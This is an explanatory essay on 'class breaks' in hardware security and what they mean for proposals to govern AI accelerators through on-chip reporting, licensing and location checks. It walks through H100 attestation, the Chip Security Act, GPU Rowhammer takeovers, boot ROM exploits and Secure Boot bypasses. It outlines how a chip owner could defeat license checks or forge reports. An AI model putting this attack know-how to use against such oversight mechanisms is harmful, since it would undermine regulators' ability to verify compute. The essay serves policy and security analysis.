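# Class breaks in hardware security and the governance of AI chips

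## Background: AI chips that report on or restrict their owners

A class break is an attack that, once developed on one device, works on every device of the same class with little further effort. Class breaks matter to AI policy because several proposals would build rules about AI computing into the hardware. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; the most familiar are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers. Under the proposals, such a chip would report its location or how much it has computed, or would not run without permission. Device-level governance means rules that the chip itself reports on or enforces, even against its owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term "on-chip governance mechanisms", while *Hardware-Enabled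 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

A hypothetical company owns 100,000 identical accelerators, a realistic number given that O'Gara and colleagues cite more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example of what a frontier developer trains on. Each chip stops computing unless it receives a new license every month, and the regulator has just declined to issue the next one. The company wants to keep using the chips, which are in its own building, where its skilled engineers can work on them unobserved. If the only way around the restriction were to open each chip's package and alter the circuitry, at one working day per chip, the whole fleet would take about 400 working years. If the engineers instead found a mistake in the startup code that all the chips share, they could write one program, load it on every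 machine, and remove the restriction within days.

The uniformity in this example results from market concentration. O'Gara and colleagues recommend chips as a point of control partly because so few firms make them, with Nvidia dominant in design and the Taiwanese company TSMC in fabrication. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Regulators and attackers therefore both have only a handful of designs to deal with.

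### From power-on to a signed report

Every accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip's small controllers beneath any program the owner loads. Whoever controls the firmware controls the chip, so manufacturers sign it. A digital signature lets anyone with the manufacturer's public key confirm that the manufacturer approved this exact code. In secure boot, each stage of the startup sequence checks the signature on the next stage before running it.

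*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on the H100, an Nvidia data center GPU. Nvidia documents little of it, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted the traffic between the chip and its driver (the program on the host computer that operates the GPU) and compared it with patents, a white paper and remarks by an Nvidia engineer on a developer forum. Some of the account is therefore inference.

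When the H100 powers up, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. It runs the boot ROM, code fixed in silicon that no update can change, which checks Nvidia's signature on the controller's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip also checks this firmware. The driver then supplies two pieces of firmware for a second controller, the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip's resources. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the first piece and lets it run, and that piece then copies the second into the GPU's memory and verifies it. A third controller, the Secure Processor, follows, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this handoff because it takes place inside the chip.

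Each check in this sequence is reliable only if the one before it is, and nothing on the GPU checks the boot ROM. This makes the boot ROM a root of trust, the small part of a chip whose correct behavior every other security check depends on. Nvidia ships the later firmware with its drivers and can replace it when someone finds a flaw, but it cannot replace the boot ROM.

Secure boot establishes that the code is Nvidia's, but it doesn't let an outsider identify the chip running the code or confirm that they are communicating with a chip at all. To make this possible, Nvidia burns a device key, a secret unique to each chip, into fuses on the silicon during manufacture. According to the patents, only the Secure Processor can read this key. The GPU combines the device key with hashes of the firmware it has loaded (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes) to derive a second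 key, the attestation key, so different firmware yields a different attestation key.

Now the chip can attest, which means making a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The exchange goes like this:

1. A verifier, whoever wants to know the chip's state, collects a chain of five certificates. The lowest vouches for the attestation key, the next for the device key, and the others lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so that a doctored driver cannot supply a false one.
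2. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to learn whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU sends its attestation report, signed with the attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component, along with the versions of the firmware and driver.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If one fails to match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

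A valid report proves only that its signer held the right key. The inference that the signer is an unmodified H100 depends on the key never having left the chip.

### What the proposals ask of a chip

Location checks are the most modest proposal and the closest to becoming law. A server at a known location measures how long a chip takes to send back a signed reply, and the delay gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. The checks are meant to catch smuggling, since US export controls bar the most advanced AI chips from China.

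Operating licenses go further. In the CNAS design, a hardened security module on each data center chip would let the chip operate only with a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module would also block chips with outdated firmware, so owners could not keep an old version to exploit a flaw in it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar scheme, which they call "offline licensing."

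Another group of mechanisms would meter computation. A US executive order once required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but the government had to rely largely on the developer's word for that figure. A secure meter on the chip could support it with a signed count. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss encrypted links between accelerators, which could show which chips were working together on a training run and, if a regulator wished, limit how many can connect.

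The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would add a separate "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator, inside a sealed enclosure, to enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on for the accelerator's use.

These proposals mix two functions, reporting and enforcement. CNAS separates "verification" from "operating licenses," and O'Gara and colleagues make a similar distinction between visibility and enforcement. A chip that only reports keeps computing regardless of what the report contains, so any consequence depends on people reading the report and acting on it. An owner who wants to evade a reporting rule gains little by disconnecting the chip from the network, because missing reports are a warning sign. The owner must instead keep supplying convincing false reports for as long as the rule lasts. To evade enforcement, the owner needs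 to make the chip run without its license. This requires no forgery, and if the license check happens offline, the regulator may never learn that anything has changed.

### An attacker who owns the device

The H100 supports attestation for a commercial purpose, confidential computing. For example, a hospital might rent a GPU in someone else's data center to process patient records without letting the data center's staff read them. The hospital's software requests an attestation report from the GPU before sending any data.

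Confidential computing therefore already treats the party that holds the machine as a potential attacker. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic between the processor and GPU, load different firmware onto the card, or pull the card out and move it. The model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks," such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues explain that these attacks are technically hard and likely to destroy the silicon.

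The risk that probing a chip will destroy it is a fair reason to worry less about a data center operator spying on a tenant, because the operator wants the records in one particular GPU and would lose them if the GPU broke. The risk is much less of a deterrent to an owner of 100,000 accelerators who wants to escape a rule, because no single chip holds anything the owner needs. The owner can take as many months as the work requires and ruin a hundred chips while learning how the design works. Losing those chips, 0.1% of the fleet, would be a modest research expense.

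CNAS noted in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. Its definition of "adversary" includes companies trying to evade regulation as well as hostile states. CNAS calls for more protection as the setting goes from minimally to covertly to openly adversarial. Tamper-evident chips, which show visible marks of interference, may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally; otherwise the chip itself has to resist tampering. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate security. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that designers plan for attackers up to and including states.

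Supporters of location checks often cite facts that are good evidence the checks can be built, but little evidence that they would survive an owner with a laboratory. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, a fact sheet, points out that GPUs can already attest to their state, that large cloud companies rely on this feature, and that working prototypes of location checks exist on the H100. But the cloud companies rely on attestation under a threat model that excludes laboratory attacks. The fact sheet also offers the reassurance that the chip's owner would control the location software. That control would not by itself let an owner forge the chip's signature, but it would make the check depend heavily on the signing key staying secret.

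### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write device-level governance into US law began as a plan for both reporting and enforcement. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. The resulting bill kept the tracking but not the boot restriction. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on May 8, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later, with Foster among the cosponsors. According to the supporters' fact sheet, the text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The fact sheet presents this as an explicit ban on both, but the wording it quotes does not forbid either.

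In July 2025, CCIA, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other industry groups urged Congress to have technical experts evaluate the approaches with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before mandating anything. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities had begun to question the security of Nvidia's processors, and that critics of the bill feared foreign buyers would turn to suppliers whose chips nobody tracked. The SIA hardened its position in March 2026, when its president, John Neuffer, refused in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) to support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. However, NBC News reported in June 2026 that six companies had written to congressional leaders in favor of the bill, arguing that verification would speed up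 export approvals and raise sales.

Despite the objections, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text of the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill record at wtfvote.us. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million in spending through 2031, which Congress would have to appropriate.

The committee's version of the bill, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The original bill allowed 180 days. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which need not be on the chip. Location pings would qualify, and so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners can move hardware before an audit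 they know is coming, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years to become mandatory, if Commerce decided to require them at all.

The risk from class breaks depends heavily on the choice of mechanism. A flaw in an accelerator's firmware could make its answers to pings untrustworthy, but it would not affect an inspector's count of serial numbers in a warehouse. The committee text partly anticipates attacks by calling for a rule that the department be told of evidence that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to disable or spoof its security mechanism. Senator Cotton's office conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof."

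In November 2026, while negotiators were considering the Act for the annual defense authorization bill, a public dispute arose over whether the industry could build the mechanisms. Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on November 12, that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes Foster as saying that when technical safeguards came up, the reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," though "they never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so this is one cosponsor's recollection of conversations. His account is still plausible,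 because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Foster's account addresses whether tracking is feasible, but not how well it would hold up against an owner determined to defeat it.

On December 3 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, though he had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for adding a set of chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defense bill's text came out on December 8. *US House set to consider defense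 bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week, but does not name the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written digest of press reports, lists the act among three chip laws in the negotiated bill and notes that none had passed as of December 9.

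Foster has meanwhile returned to the half of the original plan that the Act left out. He told MIT Technology Review that a stricter bill in the new year would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect.

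## What counts as a class break

*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that "breaks not just one system, but an entire class of systems." The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the term to a general audience in this December 2016 piece for the website Edge.

His main example is door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar who has opened one lock must start again on the next, even if it is the same model. With electronic locks, like those in hotels, someone who finds a flaw in the design may be able to make a key card that opens every door. If that person publishes the software for making the card, people with no skill can make it too. If the locks are online, an attacker could open all of them at once from anywhere.

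Schneier also contrasts fires and burglaries, which strike a few houses in a neighborhood each year, with floods and earthquakes, which hit every house there or none. Insurers can cover both kinds of risk. He argues that computers are making more of the risks in ordinary life resemble floods. He acknowledges that the analogy fails in one respect, because attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defenses and study a system to find the flaw that will do the most damage.

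In an interview with SecureWorld (2019), Schneier added that the physical world is not set up for simultaneous repairs. Cars break down at different times, so repair shops can keep up, but nobody could fix every refrigerator on the same day. Similarly, an AI chip regulator with enough staff to investigate a dozen suspicious chips a month could not investigate 100,000.

Schneier presented "class break" as an existing term in computer security. Copy protection has a related phrase, "break once, run everywhere," which means that after one person strips the protection from a copy of a game, film or song, that copy plays on anyone's machine. The two ideas differ slightly, because the hotel intruder still has to use the card on each door, while film pirates never need to attack a second copy.

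Denuvo, a copy-protection system for PC games, shows how quickly a workaround can spread to people, most of whom could not have found it themselves. Business Insider's *Hackers are playing a cat and mouse game* describes a hacker, Voksi, who built a workaround from an exploit involving a demo of the game *Doom*. By his count, more than 650,000 people used it before Denuvo fixed the flaw.

### First-break cost and repeat cost

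Schneier's definition doesn't settle whether an attack that works on every device but takes some effort each time is a class break. It helps to separate two costs. The first-break cost is the cost of finding and developing an attack that works once, including salaries, laboratory equipment and ruined chips. The repeat cost is the cost of applying the known attack to one more device. A class break has a low repeat cost, however high its first-break cost. For example, if a state laboratory spends three years and $50 million finding a flaw that anyone can then exploit by loading a program, it has found a class break. A trick that takes a week at a microscope for every use doesn't qualify, even if a student found it in an afternoon.

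Each step in Schneier's account of the electronic lock makes the break easier to repeat. Automation saves labor, a network connection saves travel, and published software removes the need for skill. Publication also spares everyone except the discoverer the expense and work of developing the first break. An owner of 500 accelerators could hardly justify a large research program to escape a rule, but could easily download software from someone else's program.

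Whether an attack is a class break is a matter of degree, because there is no natural cutoff for how easy it must be to repeat on each additional chip. Money alone is a poor measure, because a technician's day costs far less than a data center accelerator. Trained people, time and secrecy are scarcer than money, and an attack that ruins one chip in five is expensive to repeat even if the work is quick. For the hypothetical company with 100,000 accelerators, an attack that took one working day per chip would occupy 100 technicians for four years, by which time the chips would have lost much of their value. At ten minutes per chip, the same technicians would finish in about a month.

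### Failures that resemble a class break

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the vendor has a fix. The term describes timing, while "class break" describes how an attack spreads. Many flaws are both, but a flaw in the boot ROM, which no update can change, could remain a class break for as long as the chips were in use, years after the vendor learned of it. A zero-day in software that runs on only one machine is not a class break, because the attack cannot spread to other machines.

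Breaking a single device frees only that device, but it is often a step toward a class break. For example, an engineer who opens one chip and reads out its startup code may find a mistake in code that all the chips share.

A backdoor inserted during manufacture can have the same effect as a class break. If someone hides a weakness in the design or the common firmware, every chip has it, and anyone who knows about it can exploit it with little effort per chip. The people who planted the backdoor didn't have to discover anything, but an outsider who later found it by studying a chip would have a class break in the ordinary sense. A backdoor inserted in a single shipment would affect only the chips in that shipment.

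Stealing the manufacturer's signing key can also compromise a whole fleet of chips, even though the chips have no flaw. They run the thief's firmware because its signature is valid. An attacker cannot extract the signing key from a chip, which holds only the public key, so making chips tamper-resistant does not prevent the theft. The manufacturer has to prevent it by guarding the key.

An intruder who took over a central licensing server could issue valid licenses to the entire fleet without attacking any chip. This would have the same effect as a class break while it lasted, but the operator would only have to repair the server, whereas a flaw in the chips has to be fixed on each one.

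### Three borderline cases

A laboratory attack that takes a week per chip is not a class break, even if the weakness is common to the whole design and the same steps work every time. Attacking 100,000 chips this way would take about 2,000 working years, although an owner with 50 chips might still find it worthwhile. The attack could become a class break if somebody built a machine that did the week's work in a few minutes.

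The same laboratory might instead extract one chip's device key. The chip's owner could then copy the key to thousands of machines, each of which would sign attestation reports as if it were the original chip. The keys in other genuine chips would still be secret, and extracting a second one would take another week, so the chip's design has not suffered a class break. But the reporting scheme has suffered one if its verifiers accept the same key from thousands of machines, because each additional false report takes almost no work. If the verifiers notice the duplicates and revoke the key (stop accepting it), the attack ends.

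Schneier writes that attackers exploit a class break repeatedly "until the vulnerability is fixed," so a flaw that the vendor patches before anyone copies the attack is a class break that ended before it did any damage. But a patch may not count as a fix when the attacker owns the device. A hotel wants its locks repaired, whereas an owner trying to escape a rule would rather keep the flawed firmware, and may learn from the patch where the flaw was. For device-level governance, a patch ends a class break only once the chips block the old firmware or the verifiers stop accepting it.

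### GPU Rowhammer

Recent attacks on GPU memory are harder to classify, because they exploit a common weakness that takes a different form on each card. DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly opening one row drains charge from the neighboring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips counter this by detecting heavily used rows and refreshing their neighbors, but attackers get around this defense by also opening many decoy rows.

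A group at the University of Toronto was the first to make Rowhammer work on Nvidia GPUs. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flipped bits on one RTX A6000, a workstation card. The group used such flips to ruin the accuracy of machine learning models.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes over a GPU by flipping a bit in its memory. A GPU stores its page tables, the records that translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory, in the same memory that programs use. The attacker's program finds a bit it can flip, gets the GPU to put a page table there, and flips the bit so that an entry points to another of the program's own page tables. The program can then edit that table to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues also used this access to take control of the host computer.

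The attack method is the same for every vulnerable card, but the attacker must first find out which bits flip on each card. The best evidence on how cards differ comes from *GDDRHammer*, in which Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. Bits flipped on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, and those 16 needed a similar number of row openings to flip a bit, with most medians around 11,000. The density of flips varied much more, from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, and only about 9% of the flips were in positions the attack could use. Once Hu and colleagues had mapped a card's weak bits, the takeover took 63 seconds on average.

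Other groups extended the attack to more models. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) reported more than 1,100 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the strongest attack so far, opened the target rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, with one card of each tested. The table shows where bits have and have not flipped. Graphics cards and some data center cards use GDDR memory, while the largest AI accelerators use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

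| Card | Memory family | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR | Flips on 16 of 17 cards | Hu and colleagues |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR | Flips on all three | Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR | Flips | Wan and colleagues |
| RTX 6000 Ada | GDDR | No flips on 8 cards | Hu and colleagues |
| A10, L4, L40 (data center) | GDDR | No flips | Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |
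| A30 (data center) | HBM | No flips | Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |
| A100 (data center) | HBM | No flips | *GPUHammer* |

Repeating the attack on vulnerable cards now takes much less time. In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues timed the whole takeover, including the search for usable bits. On the A6000, it took 21.9 hours with the 2025 hammering method and 1.1 minutes with the new one. The new method took no more than 1.2 minutes on any of the four cards.

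Those times are for cards with error correction switched off. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Nvidia had recommended it as the main defense, and it stopped the earlier attacks. GPUThor gets past it by flipping two or three bits in the same block. With error correction on, the search for suitable bits took about four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says this worked on all four models, but the researchers could switch on error correction only for their A6000.

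On the vulnerable models, this is a class break. Because cards differ, repeating the attack on another card takes minutes or days instead of almost no time, but most of that is machine time. Each card can search its own memory, so a company with 100,000 vulnerable cards could search them all at once and finish in about four days if they all behaved like the one tested. Not all of them would, because the density of flips varies so much, and a few might have no flips at all. Still, a rule that failed on 16 cards out of 17 would have failed for most practical purposes. A four-day automated search is a much smaller obstacle than a week of laboratory work on each chip, which needs skilled people throughout.

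An owner could also avoid the longer search by turning error correction off. Error correction helps protect a card's owner from tenants and malicious programs, but it doesn't protect a regulator from the owner. The same is true of the IOMMU, a unit in the host computer that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the two attacks it covers work only when the IOMMU is disabled, as it is by default. GPUBreach works even when the IOMMU is enabled.

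Nobody has yet made the attack work on data center accelerators. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues wrote that no one had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3 memory, and GPUThor later failed on the A30. The memory may still be vulnerable. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the cards without bit flips may have different built-in defenses that require more sophisticated hammering. They tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of those cards.

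The A10 result shows how hard it can be to say which devices belong to a class. This data center card has the same GA102 processor design as the A6000, and OSG (2026), from a US consortium that shares computing power for research, lists its memory as GDDR6, the same type as the A6000's. Yet no bits flipped in the A10. The vulnerable class may therefore be narrower than all devices with that processor design or memory type, perhaps because it depends on the defenses in particular memory chips. But one A10 without flips is weak evidence, since one of the 17 A6000s also showed none. According to OSG, Nvidia recommends its data center products to customers who need higher assurance, and a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

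The attacks demonstrated so far expose other users' data and give an ordinary program control of the host computer. An owner trying to escape a rule already controls the host, so they would instead need to defeat the license check, change a usage count or obtain the device key. On the H100, the device key is in fuses, outside the memory that Rowhammer can reach. A usage count kept in ordinary GPU memory would be much easier to attack, because a program that can rewrite all of that memory could rewrite the count.

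## Flaws in boot code and firmware that every chip shares

Rowhammer varies from card to card because it depends on small physical differences between memory cells, but a manufacturer copies identical startup code and firmware onto every chip of a design. An input that makes one chip misbehave will therefore do the same to any other chip running the same version. An owner with 100,000 identical accelerators probably keeps them all on one or two firmware versions, because a uniform fleet is easier to run.

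A flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip, but an update can fix a flaw in firmware that loads later. An owner who can refuse the update or go back to the old version can keep the flaw for longer.

### Boot ROM flaws

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which went into iPhones from 2018 and 2019. Two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5, are also vulnerable. The attack combines a bug in the chip's USB controller with a mistake in how the boot ROM sets up memory protection (Mascellino, 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*). Together they let a USB device overwrite memory that the boot ROM is using, before any of Apple's later checks run.

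The attacker must have the phone in hand, put it into a recovery mode and connect it to a small microcontroller board. The attack then takes less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). Apple cannot repair the phones, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* that the only complete remedy is a device with a newer chip.

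The A13's boot ROM has a defense that the A12's lacks, called pointer authentication, which makes it harder to divert a program to the attacker's code. Paradigm Shift needed a more complicated method to get around it. But the firm published the result, so the defense made the first break harder and did little to hinder repeats. The boot ROM in the A14 and later chips appears to configure the memory protection correctly, which closes this route altogether.

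The need for physical access is a serious obstacle for a thief or a spy, but hardly one for an owner. Hobbyist boards of the kind used for usbliter8 cost about $5, so equipping 100,000 devices would cost around $500,000, less than the price of 20 high-end accelerators. At a few minutes per device, a modest team of technicians could connect the boards in weeks. An accelerator has no phone-style USB port, so the attack would need a different way in. But any boot ROM has to read something from outside itself, even if only the firmware whose signature it checks, and an owner with the accelerator on a workbench can choose what the boot ROM reads.

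Two older cases followed the same pattern. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit that worked through the USB port on iPhones from the 4S to the X. In April 2018 two groups, ReSwitched and fail0verflow, separately published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. Exploiting it also required a USB connection and a recovery mode. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then and could not fix any of them with an update. Nvidia's design allowed small corrections to the boot ROM, but only at the factory, so only consoles made from about the middle of 2018 had the fix.

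A boot ROM break does not necessarily expose everything on a chip. Apple uses a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, to control passcodes and encryption keys. usbliter8 does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, though Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM opens further lines of attack. The H100 similarly reserves its device key for the Secure Processor, so an owner who broke the first controller's boot ROM might be able to run unapproved firmware but not read the key. That could be enough to escape a license check that runs in the firmware, and might also be enough to falsify reports if the compromised code measures the firmware that loads after it.

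### The EDK II flaw

AI models at Google and Anthropic found CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in the firmware of most servers. The press described it as 16 years old in October 2026 and as 18 years old around the start of December. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the October reports counted from November 2010, when the faulty code spread to a second part of the software, while the two companies traced the original mistake to April 2008.

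The flaw is in EDK II, open-source code for UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. Kershaw (2026) reports in *This Week In Security* that nearly every firmware vendor builds on EDK II, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. A buyer who chose servers from competing manufacturers to spread the risk could therefore have ended up with the same bug in all of them.

The mistake is in the driver that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which data centers do when they set up servers in bulk. The driver copies incoming error messages into a fixed space in memory without properly checking their length, so an oversized message overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker needs no password but must be able to reach the machine while it is booting from the network, which takes seconds to a few minutes. Crashing the machine is easy, but running code on it also requires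 knowing its firmware build, so an attacker would have to adapt the attack to each build in a mixed collection of servers. In a lab test, Google's researchers got a machine to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

EDK II runs on the host computer, not on the accelerator. An owner already controls the host, so exploiting this flaw would not help the owner escape a rule enforced on the GPU itself. But the flaw shows how long a mistake can survive in widely shared code that experts have examined. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects (which bombard software with malformed input) had targeted it. The flaw also remained undiscovered when the French firm Quarkslab published nine others in the same networking package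 in January 2024, known together as PixieFail and described in SecurityWeek's *Remotely Exploitable 'PixieFail' Flaws Found in Tianocore EDK II PXE Implementation*.

The repair has been slow even though almost everyone involved wants it. The project merged a fix on October 15, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's corrected firmware is dated November 11 to 13, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Some machines will never get it, and the security researcher HD Moore expects a "forever" bug in systems that vendors no longer support. Binarly (2024), a firmware security company, had earlier reported an almost six-year-old flaw in one of Intel's server products, and Intel replied that the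 product had reached the end of its life and would get no more patches.

### AI and the first-break cost

Google's firmware team found the EDK II flaw in May 2026 using a system, built on its Gemini models, that filters and cross-checks possible bugs before an engineer reviews them. Anthropic's unreleased model found it in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, which the company's researchers checked. Faisal relays Anthropic's view that if two laboratories found the bug within weeks of each other, others with similar tools could have found it too. The dates in The Hacker News put the gap closer to four months, which if anything strengthens the warning, since a third party had longer to find the flaw.

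This is good evidence that AI has made it cheaper to find flaws in firmware. It is weaker evidence about the full first-break cost for an accelerator. EDK II is public, so the models could read it, and nobody had been assigned to maintain its networking package since mid-2023. Accelerator firmware is mostly secret, and a boot ROM has to be extracted from the chip before it can be studied. Secret firmware does tend to be exposed eventually. *Testing Whether an AI Agent Can Reverse-Engineer Firmware Encryption*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes how one of the firm's senior researchers worked out by hand the proprietary format in which SonicWall, a maker of network equipment, ships some of its firmware. But that took a skilled person a lot of effort, and an attacker would have to do similar work before starting to search for flaws.

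An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working attack, which Google's team had to do without crashing the machine. According to a podcast from Eclypsium, another firmware security company, AI models also shorten this work once somebody understands the bug. Anthropic's Mythos model missed a serious Linux flaw discussed in the same episode, so a clean AI review doesn't prove that the code is sound.

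Manufacturers can use the same tools, and for updatable firmware, attackers and defenders may be roughly evenly matched, or defenders may even have the advantage because they have the source code. The bottleneck is repairing the flaws once they are found. Between November 2025 and November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 5,087 suspected flaws to the maintainers of software projects, who had patched 629 of them. Many of the reports were presumably recent, and some may have been false alarms, but the backlog is still large.

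A boot ROM is a worse case because the manufacturer can find and fix its flaws only before production, with the tools available at the time, while attackers can keep searching for as long as the chips are valuable. A boot ROM finalized in 2024 has to withstand attackers using the AI models of 2030. A design-stage estimate of the first-break cost is therefore likely to be too high for the later years of the chip's life.

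### Signature checks that accept the wrong code

In February 2025 AMD and Google disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD's processors check signatures on microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that AMD can update. The processor is supposed to accept only updates signed by AMD. Google's researchers found that the check used an unsuitable method of fingerprinting the code, which let them create microcode that passed as AMD's without needing AMD's signing key. Several generations of processors had the same flaw, starting with the first Zen chips of 2017.

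An attacker needed administrator control of the machine, which its owner has. AMD could repair the flaw with new microcode and firmware. It also made the attestation report show whether a machine had the repair, so customers renting the processor could refuse to send data to an unrepaired machine. This check is a useful model for device-level governance because it doesn't rely on the owner's word.

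An attacker can also get past a working boot check by using an approved program that has a known flaw. Microsoft signs small programs called shims, which allow Linux to start on computers that use Secure Boot. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 old shims with flaws that had been known for about a decade. Microsoft had never withdrawn its approval, so computers still accepted them. An attacker could bring one of these shims to a machine that had never used it and use it to start unapproved code. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) relays a report that this made Secure Boot trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

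Releasing fixed shims is not enough, because an attacker can still use the old ones. Microsoft has to block the old shims by adding them to a list of forbidden signatures that every computer must apply. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a notice from the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a computer no longer accepts the old shims once it has applied the updated list. Computers remain vulnerable if their owners never apply it.

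### Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent for a usage limit on GPUs is a restriction Nvidia imposed in 2021 for commercial reasons. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. On February 18, a week before the launch of the RTX 3060, Nvidia announced that the card would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half. When people predicted that miners would modify the driver, a company spokesman answered that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop them from removing the limiter.

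Within a month, in March, Nvidia itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that switched the limiter off on some configurations because it contained code meant for internal development. The driver was genuine, so no one had to defeat the handshake. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating, and miners had no reason to install a newer version.

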